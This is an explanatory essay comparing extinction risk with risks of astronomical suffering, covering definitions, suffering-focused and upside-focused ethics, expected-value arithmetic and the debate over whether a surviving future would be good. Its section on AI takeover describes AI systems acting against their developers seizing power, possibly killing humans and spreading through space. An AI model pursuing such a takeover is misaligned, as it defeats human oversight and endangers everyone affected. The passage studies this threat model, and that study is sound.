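# Reducing extinction risk and reducing suffering risk: where they conflict and where they agree

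## What are extinction risks and suffering risks?

An extinction risk is a chance that humanity dies out and leaves no descendants or successors to carry on its civilisation. A suffering risk (s-risk) is a chance of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. Researchers who study the very long-term future work on both, and most of them start from the idea that almost everyone who will ever live may still be unborn. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) roughly estimates that at least 10¹⁶ human lives lie ahead if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years. His estimate is 10⁵² lives if humanity's descendants spread through the reachable universe and their minds mostly run on computers instead of brains.

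Anyone who values those lives has a reason to prevent human extinction. But nothing guarantees that the lives will be good, and in a population of that size even a small share could suffer more than all the people and animals in history. Some altruists therefore prioritize survival while others prioritize preventing such suffering, and it is not obvious that work on one goal helps the other.

### The three kinds of risk

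Extinction risk is one kind of existential risk, which is the chance of extinction or of any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the classic definition and sorts dangers by how many people they would affect and how badly. At one end is a stolen car, which affects one person and is endurable. At the other are disasters that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The simplest example of extinction is an asteroid impact that kills everyone. An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive, possibly for a very long time, under a world government that nobody could ever overthrow and that allowed them only a small fraction of the good things open to them.

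In his later paper Bostrom split existential risk into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early; it may survive but never reach technological maturity; it may reach maturity in a form so irreparably flawed that little of value comes of it; or it may make a good start and later ruin it. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology, so it would not count as extinction if our descendants altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, a voluntary end to the species should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that would be fairly benign under some theories of value, so the later definition leaves open how bad extinction would be.

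One example of an s-risk is that a civilisation might run its industry on vast numbers of digital workers, software minds that can feel pain but have no language to report it. Nobody intends or notices their suffering. Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), described a similar case in his talk *S-risks* (2017). Whether software could feel anything is controversial, but Daniel points out that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle.

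Malice is only one possible cause of an s-risk. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a side effect of some other large project, agential if someone inflicts it on purpose, and natural if it arises without anyone's intervention, as the suffering of wild animals does now. The nearest precedent is factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat each year has grown to about 70 billion, though hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer.

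Definitions of s-risk differ slightly in what they compare the suffering with. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) compares it with all the suffering that has occurred on Earth. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares it with expected future suffering, which is the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, then summed. Under this second definition, the suffering must be large relative to that total, or at least to the part of it that people can influence. In practice, the same scenarios tend to qualify under both definitions.

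### Which outcomes fall under which heading

| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Suffering on the scale of an s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| A permanent tyranny rules an Earth-bound humanity | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| A civilisation fills the galaxy and most lives in it are miserable | No | Yes | Yes |
| A civilisation fills the galaxy; 99% thrive and 1% are in agony | No | Depends on one's moral view | Yes |
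| An AI kills all humans, then expands and creates suffering minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A future can count as an s-risk even if it is not hellish overall. Gloor's essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes a future with 99 happy lives for every one in agony. If that future held 10⁵² lives, 10⁵⁰ of them would be in agony, far more suffering than in all of Earth's past, yet many people would judge the future as a whole very good and worth bringing about. Althaus and Gloor give a more lopsided example, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. They class it as an s-risk but not an existential risk, since nearly all of the future's potential survives.

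In his talk, Daniel describes s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but he has to qualify this for the same reason. He asks his audience to imagine a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who believes the happiness outweighs the suffering can say that humanity has reached its full potential there, so an s-risk has occurred without an existential catastrophe. Those who disagree will say that humanity's potential has been wasted.

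Sotala and Gloor divide the bad outcomes further, into three types. In the mildest, a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In the second, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time. In the worst, the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live. They say a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept either of the milder types in exchange for a still larger amount of happiness, but would want to avoid the worst under all circumstances.

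### AI takeover and extinction

In an AI takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. This would not necessarily kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and would cause human extinction in about one case in four. He reasons that the AI systems' industrial expansion would kill everyone as a by-product if they had no motive to spare people. But keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually command, so even a slight motive might be enough. John Clark Levin expects a different spread of outcomes, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the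 topic very speculative, and his one-in-four figure is a sum of several guesses, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

The distinction does not depend on the number. Whether or not any humans survive an AI takeover, humanity loses control of the future, and the systems that took control may carry on for a very long time. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is generally intelligent, he argues, it will expand beyond the solar system and need science, experiments, and large numbers of robots to run its mines and factories. Some of these might be able to suffer. Unlike an asteroid that kills everyone, an AI takeover may leave behind something that colonises space, so an s-risk can come true even after the last human has died.

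### Moral views that put one risk first

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree, partly for moral reasons, about which risk deserves more effort. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, priority over creating happiness. Most such views leave room for other things that matter, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), an essay that argues largely from thought experiments. In one, you have time to fly to only one of two planets. You can rescue 1,000 beings from misery on the first, or create a million happy beings on the second, which is empty. Many people would choose the rescue. In another, you choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss.

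The essay acknowledges that some people would take the torture and the bliss, but argues that accepting this trade for oneself is different from imposing it across lives, where one being suffers and another enjoys the reward. Turning the two-planets intuition into a theory is a harder problem. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to formulate any acceptable theory of value on which adding happy people to the world is neutral.

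Gloor's essay also distinguishes views by their practical implications, given what we know about the world. A view is downside-focused if it implies that the best use of effort is to make bad futures less likely, and upside-focused if it implies that the priority is to secure very good futures, and so usually survival. To illustrate downside-focused reasoning, Gloor supposes a 10% chance that the future carries on exactly like the present, with all its suffering on a single planet, and a 10% chance that it contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Turning every present-like future into a paradise would then prevent far less suffering than cutting the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point.

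Several moral commitments tend to lead to a downside-focused view:

- Happiness consists in the absence of suffering, so that adding pleasure to a contented mind achieves little or nothing (a position called tranquilism).
- Happiness has value of its own, but suffering weighs more.
- A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is (prioritarianism), or inequality of welfare is itself bad.
- It is bad if a being's preferences go unsatisfied, but no gain to create a new preference and then satisfy it (antifrustrationism).
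- Creating a miserable individual is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.
- Preventing suffering or violations of rights is a central duty in its own right, whatever the totals of welfare.

Upside-focused commitments are more familiar. Classical utilitarians think creating a happy life is as good as creating a comparably miserable one is bad, so if they expect the future to go well, they usually want a lot of it. Others value profound experiences and life projects as well as pleasure, or think the continued existence of conscious life matters more than almost anything that happens within it. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the human future as a shared project to which each generation owes some loyalty. This gives a reason to care about survival that doesn't depend on adding up people's happiness.

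Whether someone is upside-focused or downside-focused depends both on their moral commitments and on how easily they can change each outcome. Suppose a utilitarian with symmetrical values scores a utopia at +100 and an equally large dystopia at −100. If a year's work could either raise the chance of the utopia by one in a million or lower the chance of the dystopia by three in a million, working against the dystopia has three times the expected value. The utilitarian is then downside-focused, despite caring just as much about happiness as before. Conversely, someone who gives suffering double weight is upside-focused if good futures are more than twice as easy to bring about as equally large bad ones are to prevent.

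Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. Althaus and Gloor think that creating vast happiness without vast suffering is like hitting a bull's-eye, while avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier. They add that few people have tried, so easy opportunities probably remain. DiGiovanni agrees that the field is neglected, but says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of the work for anyone optimistic about the future.

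### Where the concern came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave researchers a common name, "existential risk", for threats to the whole human future, though many went on to use it to mean only extinction. Brian Tomasik, an essayist chiefly concerned with reducing suffering, argued in an essay first written in December 2011 that the spread of civilisation into space would probably increase total suffering. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Bostrom allowed that his scale of severity could extend beyond death to a "hellish" level, but he set the possibility aside. Althaus and Gloor took it up in 2016. They objected that the established definition of existential risk groups futures full of suffering with futures that have nobody in them, and they proposed s-risks as a separate category. Daniel brought the idea to a wider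 audience with a 2017 talk in Boston, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited time and money.

Daniel said in a talk that some work on AI safety and AI policy reduces both risks. By contrast, he said, disaster shelters and protection against a deadly pandemic may make survival more likely but, to a first approximation, do not change how the future goes if humanity survives. Althaus and Gloor likened such efforts to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures, some of them terrible. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) examines suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

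## Why might preventing extinction increase future suffering?

Althaus and Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk compares possible futures to lottery tickets. A tiny share of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards. The better tickets bring vast happiness, possibly with some serious suffering. Althaus and Gloor liken these to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The bad tickets bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction makes humanity more likely to draw a ticket but doesn't change the mix of tickets.

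People who mainly want to prevent suffering would rather reduce the chance of futures with terrible suffering than increase the chance that humanity survives. They don't have to want humanity to go extinct, and Althaus and Gloor advise them to cooperate closely with people who work on extinction risk.

The comparison applies to pure extinction-risk reduction, which raises the chance of survival without changing the quality of surviving futures. Many real measures affect both. For example, Althaus and Gloor mention work on global stability, which plausibly makes survival more likely and surviving futures better.

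### Four possible futures

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor compares four equally long futures to show how much is at stake in the worst outcomes.

| Future | What it is like | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Earth stays as it is, with poverty, illness, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young | One planet's worth | One planet's worth |
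| Small paradise | Everyone on Earth is always happy, and nobody leaves | None | One planet's worth, at new heights |
| Astronomical paradise | The same, across many galaxies | None | Vast |
| Astronomical suffering | A vast population spreads through space; nine in ten suffer moderately and one in ten severely | Vast | Little or none |

In Gloor's earlier example, business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance. Suppose a business-as-usual future contains one unit of suffering and an astronomical-suffering future contains N units. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of expected suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would prevent 0.01 × (N − 1) units, which is more if N exceeds 11. N could be enormous. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill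 and other special guests* (2025), an online written debate, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that a civilisation from Earth could affect about 10²² stars.

Measured by suffering alone, three of Gloor's four futures (business as usual and the two paradises) are almost tied, and the fourth, astronomical suffering, is far worse. Extinction is not one of the four, but if it leaves an empty universe, it ranks close to the first three. Preventing extinction would then do little to reduce suffering, and it would make astronomical suffering possible.

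People with upside-focused views see the largest difference in value between astronomical paradise and everything else. Many of them would not even count the small paradise as especially good by comparison. Gloor also describes a future with one life in agony for every 99 happy ones. Upside-focused people rank this future close to a perfect paradise, while strongly downside-focused people place it well on the way to astronomical suffering.

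Gloor does not present the four futures as a forecast. He thinks humanity is unlikely to stay as it is for long, and that futures as bad as his worst case are very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain some happiness. He also thinks paradise is unlikely, and guesses that if civilisation spreads through space, a near-best outcome is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of outcomes with much less happiness.

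### Suffering by action and by omission

A civilisation that spreads through space might also relieve suffering it finds there. Gloor therefore distinguishes s-risks by action, in which human activity creates vast suffering that would not otherwise exist, from s-risks by omission, in which the suffering exists anyway and humanity fails to prevent it. Extinction would end nearly all the risk of suffering by action, unless something else took humanity's place, but it would also end any chance of humanity relieving suffering that exists anyway.

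Gloor considers suffering by action the greater concern. The observable universe appears to be empty, so there may be nobody out there to help. A large-scale rescue would also require people with compassionate values to gain firm control of the future, which he thinks is arguably unlikely. He does suggest that a superintelligent AI with human values might plausibly help from a distance by trading with AIs elsewhere in the universe for less suffering.

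The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik objects that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone. Spreading life would also be easier than rescuing it, since a small capsule of microbes is simpler to send than a probe that can look after animals.

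His main reason is that a civilisation could capture much more of a star's light than life on a planet does, which is only a tiny fraction. With that energy, it could run orders of magnitude more computation than biology does now, some of it in minds that can feel. Unless suffering was extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would rise. This would apply even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and humanity was committed to helping them.

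Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that human space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, based on personal judgement rather than a model. He also gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in ordinary physical processes throughout the universe. In that case, an advanced civilisation might be able to reduce this suffering by re-engineering those processes, and the suffering left unprevented without colonisation could outweigh the suffering colonisation would cause.

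### The arithmetic

The argument so far fits in one line:

expected suffering = p × S(survival) + (1 − p) × S(extinction)

Here p is the probability that humanity survives, S(survival) is the average amount of suffering across the futures in which it survives, and S(extinction) is the average across the futures in which it dies out. Suppose p is 0.90, with 100 units of suffering if humanity survives and 5 if it dies out. Expected suffering is then 90 + 0.5 = 90.5 units. If a project raises p to 0.91, expected suffering rises by 0.95 units, to 91 + 0.45 = 91.45.

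A second project could cancel this by reducing suffering in surviving futures, S(survival), from 100 to about 98.96, a cut of about 1.04%. That percentage would be the same for a larger future, even if both amounts of suffering were a billion times greater, but it depends on how likely humanity is to survive to begin with. If p started at 0.50, cancelling the same one-point rise would take a cut of about 1.86%. Nobody has measured how much work it takes to gain a point of survival or to remove 1% of future suffering, so the formula cannot show which project is the better use of a year.

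The average also doesn't show how the suffering is distributed. An S(survival) of 100 could mean that every surviving future contains 100 units, or that one in 100 contains 10,000 and the rest contain none. In the second case, lowering the chance of the terrible future by about a hundredth of a percentage point would offset the suffering added by the extra percentage point of survival. This is why people who focus on suffering spend so much time on unlikely scenarios. However, one of the essays that *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* summarises concludes that extreme outcomes mostly determine the value of preventing extinction, and that very good ones are more likely than very bad ones because more agents will pursue valuable things than harmful ones.

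### Weighing suffering against happiness

A rise in expected suffering does not by itself make the future worse. Almost any growing population will suffer more in total unless lives improve fast enough to offset the growth. Suppose one person in a thousand lives in severe pain, which is 8 million people out of 8 billion. If the population doubles and the rate of severe pain falls by 40%, the number rises to 9.6 million, even though each person's risk is lower. Saving a child from drowning also increases expected suffering, because the child will suffer at times later in life.

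To conclude that the future gets worse on balance, a person has to decide how much happiness can make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor call this the person's normative exchange rate. By their rule, preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate.

Suppose the surviving future in the invented example contains 1,000 units of happiness as well as its 100 units of suffering. Someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering values that future at +900. Someone who requires 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering values it at −9,000. They agree on every fact, including that each extra percentage point of survival probability adds 0.95 units of expected suffering. Survival is better than extinction for anyone who requires fewer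 than about 10.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. That threshold is slightly above the future's 10-to-1 ratio of happiness to suffering because extinction in this example would still leave 5 units of suffering.

Real exchange rates between happiness and suffering are harder to state because there is no single correct way to measure both on one scale. Gloor guesses that a view is clearly downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. At lower rates, whether a view is downside-focused depends on its details. Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering if extremes of each count equally. On that estimate, someone who weighs them equally should want humanity to survive, even though survival adds to expected suffering.

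Some people don't accept that new happiness can make up for suffering. In the Tremlett debate, the independent researcher Michael St Jules said that creating a happy being is no benefit in itself. He thinks preventing extinction is good mainly because it saves the billions of people who would otherwise die. If humanity survives, its descendants could far outnumber those people, so he thinks making the descendants' lives go well is the higher priority.

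The usual case for preventing extinction assumes that the future will be good on balance. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, approximates the value of the future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. Forethought assumes that Flourishing is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would make the expected value of the future worse. Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) focuses on this assumption. It argues that the less confident people are in a good future, the more they should shift from "population risks", which affect how many individuals will exist, to "quality risks", which affect how their lives go.

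Forethought also argues that the futures people save may be worse than average. For example, the world might be equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% of its maximum and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing would then be 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, and expected Flourishing is 1.9%. If badly run worlds also contain more suffering, the average S(survival) understates the suffering in the futures saved. If those futures contained 150 units of suffering instead of the 100 in the earlier example, an extra percentage point of survival would add 1.45 units of expected suffering instead of 0.95. Forethought regards the correlation between risk and low value as debatable, since some conditions could make the future both more dangerous and more valuable.

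### What the argument assumes

Humanity's survival would increase expected suffering on an astronomical scale only if it is likely to lead to space colonisation, some of that colonisation goes badly, and extinction would leave little suffering behind.

Both sides usually accept that space colonisation is likely enough to matter, because the vast numbers of happy lives that optimists expect also depend on it. Althaus and Gloor add that almost any powerful agent would want the resources in space, whatever its goals. The chance of colonisation does not have to be high to matter, because a future in space could be so much larger. If humanity flourished but never left the solar system, its survival would still add suffering, but far less.

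The claim that some colonisation would go badly is more controversial. Althaus and Gloor point out that things could go wrong in many ways, so no particular disaster has to be likely. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. Their scenarios are not fully independent, though, because several would be ruled out together if software cannot suffer. Gloor also appeals to history, in which competition, indifference, hatred and war have all caused large-scale suffering. He suggests that a few extreme events may account for most of the harm, so the absence of a third world war so far is only weakly reassuring.

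Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who also took part in the Tremlett debate, expects suffering to be a very small portion of what our descendants do with their energy. That is a good reason to doubt that the future will be bad on balance, but a weaker reason to doubt that total suffering will grow, since even a millionth of the energy of 10²² stars is the energy of 10¹⁶ stars. John also worries that the worst outcomes would be very bad.

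*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) takes a more sceptical position, arguing that we may have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic predictions decline toward chance within about five years. Under complete ignorance, good and bad futures are equally likely and the expected net value is zero, which undermines confident pessimism as much as confident optimism. But expected suffering is still above zero, because happiness can offset suffering in a net total but the amount of suffering can never be negative.

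The result could reverse if the third assumption, that extinction leaves little suffering behind, is false. Brauner and Grosse-Holz object in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe may not stay empty. Another species from Earth, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space instead, possibly with worse results. If S(extinction) in the invented example were 80 instead of 5, an extra percentage point of survival probability would add only 0.2 units of expected suffering. If it were 120, the extra point would prevent 0.2 units, and even someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to want humanity to survive.

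## Would a surviving future contain more good than bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit took up this question at the end of the last book published in his lifetime. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen calls the discussion brief and inconclusive, though Parfit leaned towards yes and believed our descendants might make the future very good.

People who value humanity's existence for its own sake can want it to survive even if the good and bad in its future are closely balanced. James Fanciullo, of Lingnan University, argues against counting any such value in addition to the welfare of future lives. If he is right, the case for preventing extinction depends more on how well those lives go.

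In their 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate whether a surviving future would contain more good than bad. They assume that welfare adds up across all sentient beings, and that creating a being with a good life is good. Since most expected future lives would be in space, they mainly ask whether colonising space would be good. DiGiovanni's long 2021 reply disputes both their moral assumptions and their expectations about future behaviour.

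### Projecting from today's humans and animals

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin with a simple projection in which humanity spreads through space much as it is now, along with its farms and wildlife. For every human alive today, there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

Human lives are probably good on average. Most people in surveys call themselves happy, and Americans rate their happiness at about 65 out of 100 when researchers ask them during the day. But people can find life worth living for reasons other than how it feels, and the agony of a few might outweigh the mild contentment of many. About 93% of farmed animals live in factory farms, and their lives are probably bad on balance. The welfare of wild animals is very unclear. Most small animals die young, often painfully, so their average welfare could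 be negative too.

Whether the future contains more good than bad depends on how much a small animal counts compared with a human. In the essay's mathematical model, if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, happy humans outweigh suffering wild animals and the projected future is good. If each being counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the suffering wild animals outweigh the happy humans and the projected future is bad.

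The choice of weighting can change whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose, in round numbers, that a human has 10¹¹ neurons, an insect has 10⁵, and a space colony contains 100,000 insects for each human. If weight is proportional to neuron count, a human counts as much as a million insects, so the insects together have a tenth of the human's weight. If weight is proportional to the square root of neuron count, a human counts as much as a thousand insects, so the insects together have a hundred times the human's weight. If each human life is worth +1 and each insect life −1 before weighting, the colony scores +0.9 per human by neuron count and −99 by square root.

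The number of insects matters too. With 100 million insects per human, the low end of today's range, the insects in this example would together count for 100 times as much as the human, even when weighted by neuron count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall, but they include the future ratio of insects to humans among several low-confidence assumptions that could reverse their result.

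DiGiovanni also puts little weight on the projection, since technology will probably remove the worst of today's problems, including factory farming. But he is wary of optimism, because someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have been proved badly wrong by factory farming. Digital minds could be the next such source, because they may seem even stranger to people than animals do. Wildlife is another concern, because even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity fills a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulations of them, would add about as much expected wildlife as Earth has now.

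### What future agents would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on a second argument, about what future agents will want. They expect our descendants, or whatever other agents control the future, to have tools powerful enough to shape the world to their preferences. Some of those preferences will be other-regarding, which means the agents would hold them even with nothing to gain. For example, a soldier who wants enemies dead out of hatred, and not just to take their land, has an other-regarding preference rather than a purely selfish one. Other-regarding preferences matter most for beings that cannot protect themselves.

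The essay compares the preferences of future agents with those we would hold after long and well-informed reflection. The two could be parallel, meaning future agents value what we would value; orthogonal, meaning they care about things that leave us indifferent; or anti-parallel, meaning they value exactly what we would think bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents could plausibly have preferences parallel to ours, because they will have more knowledge and more time to reflect, and may even be able to sample other beings' experiences. If values drift instead, they will probably end up unrelated to ours, like those of an AI that only values paperclips, rather than opposed to ours, since there are vastly more unrelated goals than exactly opposite ones.

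Happiness and suffering created deliberately could matter more than those that arise as side effects, because deliberate effort is more efficient. A mind designed for happiness might produce orders of magnitude more of it per unit of energy than a mind designed for work. The human brain, by comparison, uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes to the most intense experiences. A civilisation could therefore be good on balance even if it used most of its resources for morally neutral things, as long as it devoted a small share to very happy minds and almost nothing to minds designed to suffer.

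The essay concludes that space colonisation would be good on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of welfare-based views, and bad only on fairly strongly suffering-focused ones. It also argues that other civilisations would probably do worse than ours, and that leaving the decision to later generations has modest value.

#### Suffering as a by-product

DiGiovanni replies that vast suffering can happen even if nobody wants it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, citing slavery and factory farming as cases where the side effects did more harm than the intended effects did good. They disagree with him about how large such side effects will be. They expect that a civilisation could spare its digital workers most of their suffering without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for the workers would prevent much of it. DiGiovanni expects powerful agents to treat powerless ones badly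 whenever it is even mildly convenient.

Humanity's treatment of animals supports DiGiovanni's view. Limited data suggest that most people say they care about farm animal welfare, yet meat consumption per head has grown for more than 50 years. Digital workers could be easier to protect, since their designers would choose what they feel. But if suffering helped them learn or perform a task, preventing it would make them worse at it.

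*The Future Might Not Be So Great* lists factory farming and wild-animal suffering in arguments both for and against expecting a good future. This suffering can count as unintended, which suggests that people mostly mean well, or as intended, because people could do something about it and choose not to.

#### Selection for existence

A species whose members all thought life was not worth its suffering would leave few descendants, as would a culture that discouraged having children. DiGiovanni therefore expects surviving civilisations to favour existence, and to spread life even where much of it is miserable. Future agents might still do this after reflecting for a very long time, because selection would have shaped the intuitions they started from.

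This makes the idea of parallel preferences somewhat less reassuring. A future could match the considered values of most people alive today and still be terrible by the standards of someone who puts suffering first. But an evolutionary explanation of why people value existence doesn't show that they are wrong to value it. DiGiovanni also acknowledges biases in the other direction, since people have so far experienced deeper suffering than happiness and may underestimate how good future lives could feel.

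Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that competition rewards patience more than selfishness, because patient altruists will also gather resources and defend them. Tomasik finds the argument valid but doubts that such altruists would have an advantage over corporations and governments that plan less far ahead. He notes that humane values have only mild control over the world now, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. It is also unclear how long selection would continue. If a single power gained permanent control, selection would stop, and the outcome would depend on that power's values.

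### Is happiness harder to create than suffering?

In Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, a person can plug into a device that supplies any experiences they like for the rest of their life. Many people would refuse, because they also want real friends, real achievements and contact with the world. On their view, a good future needs many things, and a future that lacks one of them could lose most of its value.

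Suffering seems to require much less than the complex good that is supposed to outweigh it. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure with a world containing only intense physical pain. The first may be somewhat good, but the second is vastly worse than nothing. If that is right, most imperfect futures would contain plenty of simple suffering and little complex good. The future could still be good on average, but only if the rare excellent futures were good enough to make up for the rest.

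People who think happiness is the only good can mostly avoid this problem, because happiness may be as simple to produce as pain. The argument is also weaker against people who think simple pleasures cancel simple pains even in an imperfect world. It is strongest against people who reject the experience machine and expect the average future to be very good.

Evolution may have made pain easier to produce than pleasure in animals, but the same may not be true of designed minds. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain, so animals evolved to put avoiding injury ahead of almost everything else. Boredom also limits pleasure, because an animal that enjoyed eating forever would do nothing else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that these pressures would not apply to a digital mind. Nobody yet knows whether such a mind would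 feel anything by default, or whether its feelings would be good or bad.

### Exchange rates between happiness and suffering

The disagreements about by-products, selection and the preferences of future agents are empirical, but nobody can settle them now. How much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering is mainly a moral question. How much weight to give insects is partly empirical and partly moral, since it depends on what insects feel and on how much a faint or uncertain feeling should count.

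An estimate from the exchange shows how the empirical and moral questions interact. In a rough calculation of how much existing suffering future agents might relieve elsewhere in the universe, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that those agents spend 40 times as many resources on goals parallel to ours as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni would allow a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, which is low enough to reverse the result. For illustration, the table shows the future's net value per unit of suffering if these were also the ratios of happiness to suffering.

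| Units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering | Net value at 40 to 1 | Net value at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +39 | +9 |
| 20 | +20 | −10 |
| 100 | −60 | −90 |
| 1,000 | −960 | −990 |

The choice between the two ratios changes whether the future seems good or bad only for someone whose exchange rate lies between 10 and 40. A classical utilitarian would think the future good at either ratio, and someone with an exchange rate of 100 would think it bad at either. Suffering produced as a by-product could matter more than this choice. If neglected workers added another 19 units of suffering to the 40-to-1 future, it would contain 40 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and anyone with an exchange rate above 2 would think it bad.

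The bottom two rows use the exchange rates at which Gloor would call a view clearly downside-focused (*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*). For the far future, he thinks the relevant comparison is between the best and worst states that advanced technology could produce, and presumably nobody has experienced either.

Many people would agree from experience that the worst pain is much stronger than the greatest pleasure. Gloor describes two interpretations of this. It may be an accident of biology, because evolution had more reason to stop animals from giving themselves endless pleasure than endless pain. In that case, future minds might be able to feel happiness as intense as the worst suffering. Or suffering may have a moral urgency that even perfect happiness lacks, and no technology would change that.

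### The very repugnant conclusion

Parfit noticed that if a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. In 2003, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described a worse version, the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also includes a great many people in misery.

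Suppose one world has a million people at a welfare of +100 each, for a total of 100 million. Another has a billion people in agony at −100 each and a vast number at +0.01. Simple addition ranks the second world higher once it contains more than about 10 trillion people at +0.01. DiGiovanni considers this result unacceptable. He thinks a world with no suffering and as much happiness as anyone likes should never rank below a world in which any number of people experience only extreme suffering.

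Giving suffering extra weight does not solve the problem. If each unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much, the number of barely happy people required rises to about 10 quadrillion, but with that many, the world of agony is still better. To avoid the conclusion completely, a theory must limit the trade-offs it allows between happiness and suffering. Under a lexical view, no amount of mild happiness, and perhaps no happiness at all, can make up for suffering beyond a certain intensity.

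A common reply is that such intuitions come from scope neglect, the failure of people's feelings to grow in proportion to the numbers involved. Nobody can imagine 10 trillion slightly good lives, so the billion victims dominate people's judgment. DiGiovanni answers that ignoring scale is sometimes reasonable. For example, it would seem wrong to torture a person for an hour to create 10¹⁰⁰ beautiful planets that nobody would ever see. This example does little to answer the objection, however, because people who value only welfare already think unseen beauty is worth nothing.

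Everyday behaviour may also suggest that people accept such trades. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argues that people take tiny risks of terrible outcomes, including kidnap and torture, for modest benefits. Five newcomers to the subject examined his argument in a 2022 red-teaming exercise, having agreed in advance to argue against reducing extinction risk. One of them replied that people are bad at judging very small probabilities, so their habits are weak evidence of what a rational person would accept. The same person also challenged the assumption that any amount of suffering can be outweighed by a finite amount of happiness. A little happiness may be enough to outweigh mild pain, but the amount needed could rise without limit as the suffering approaches some level of severity.

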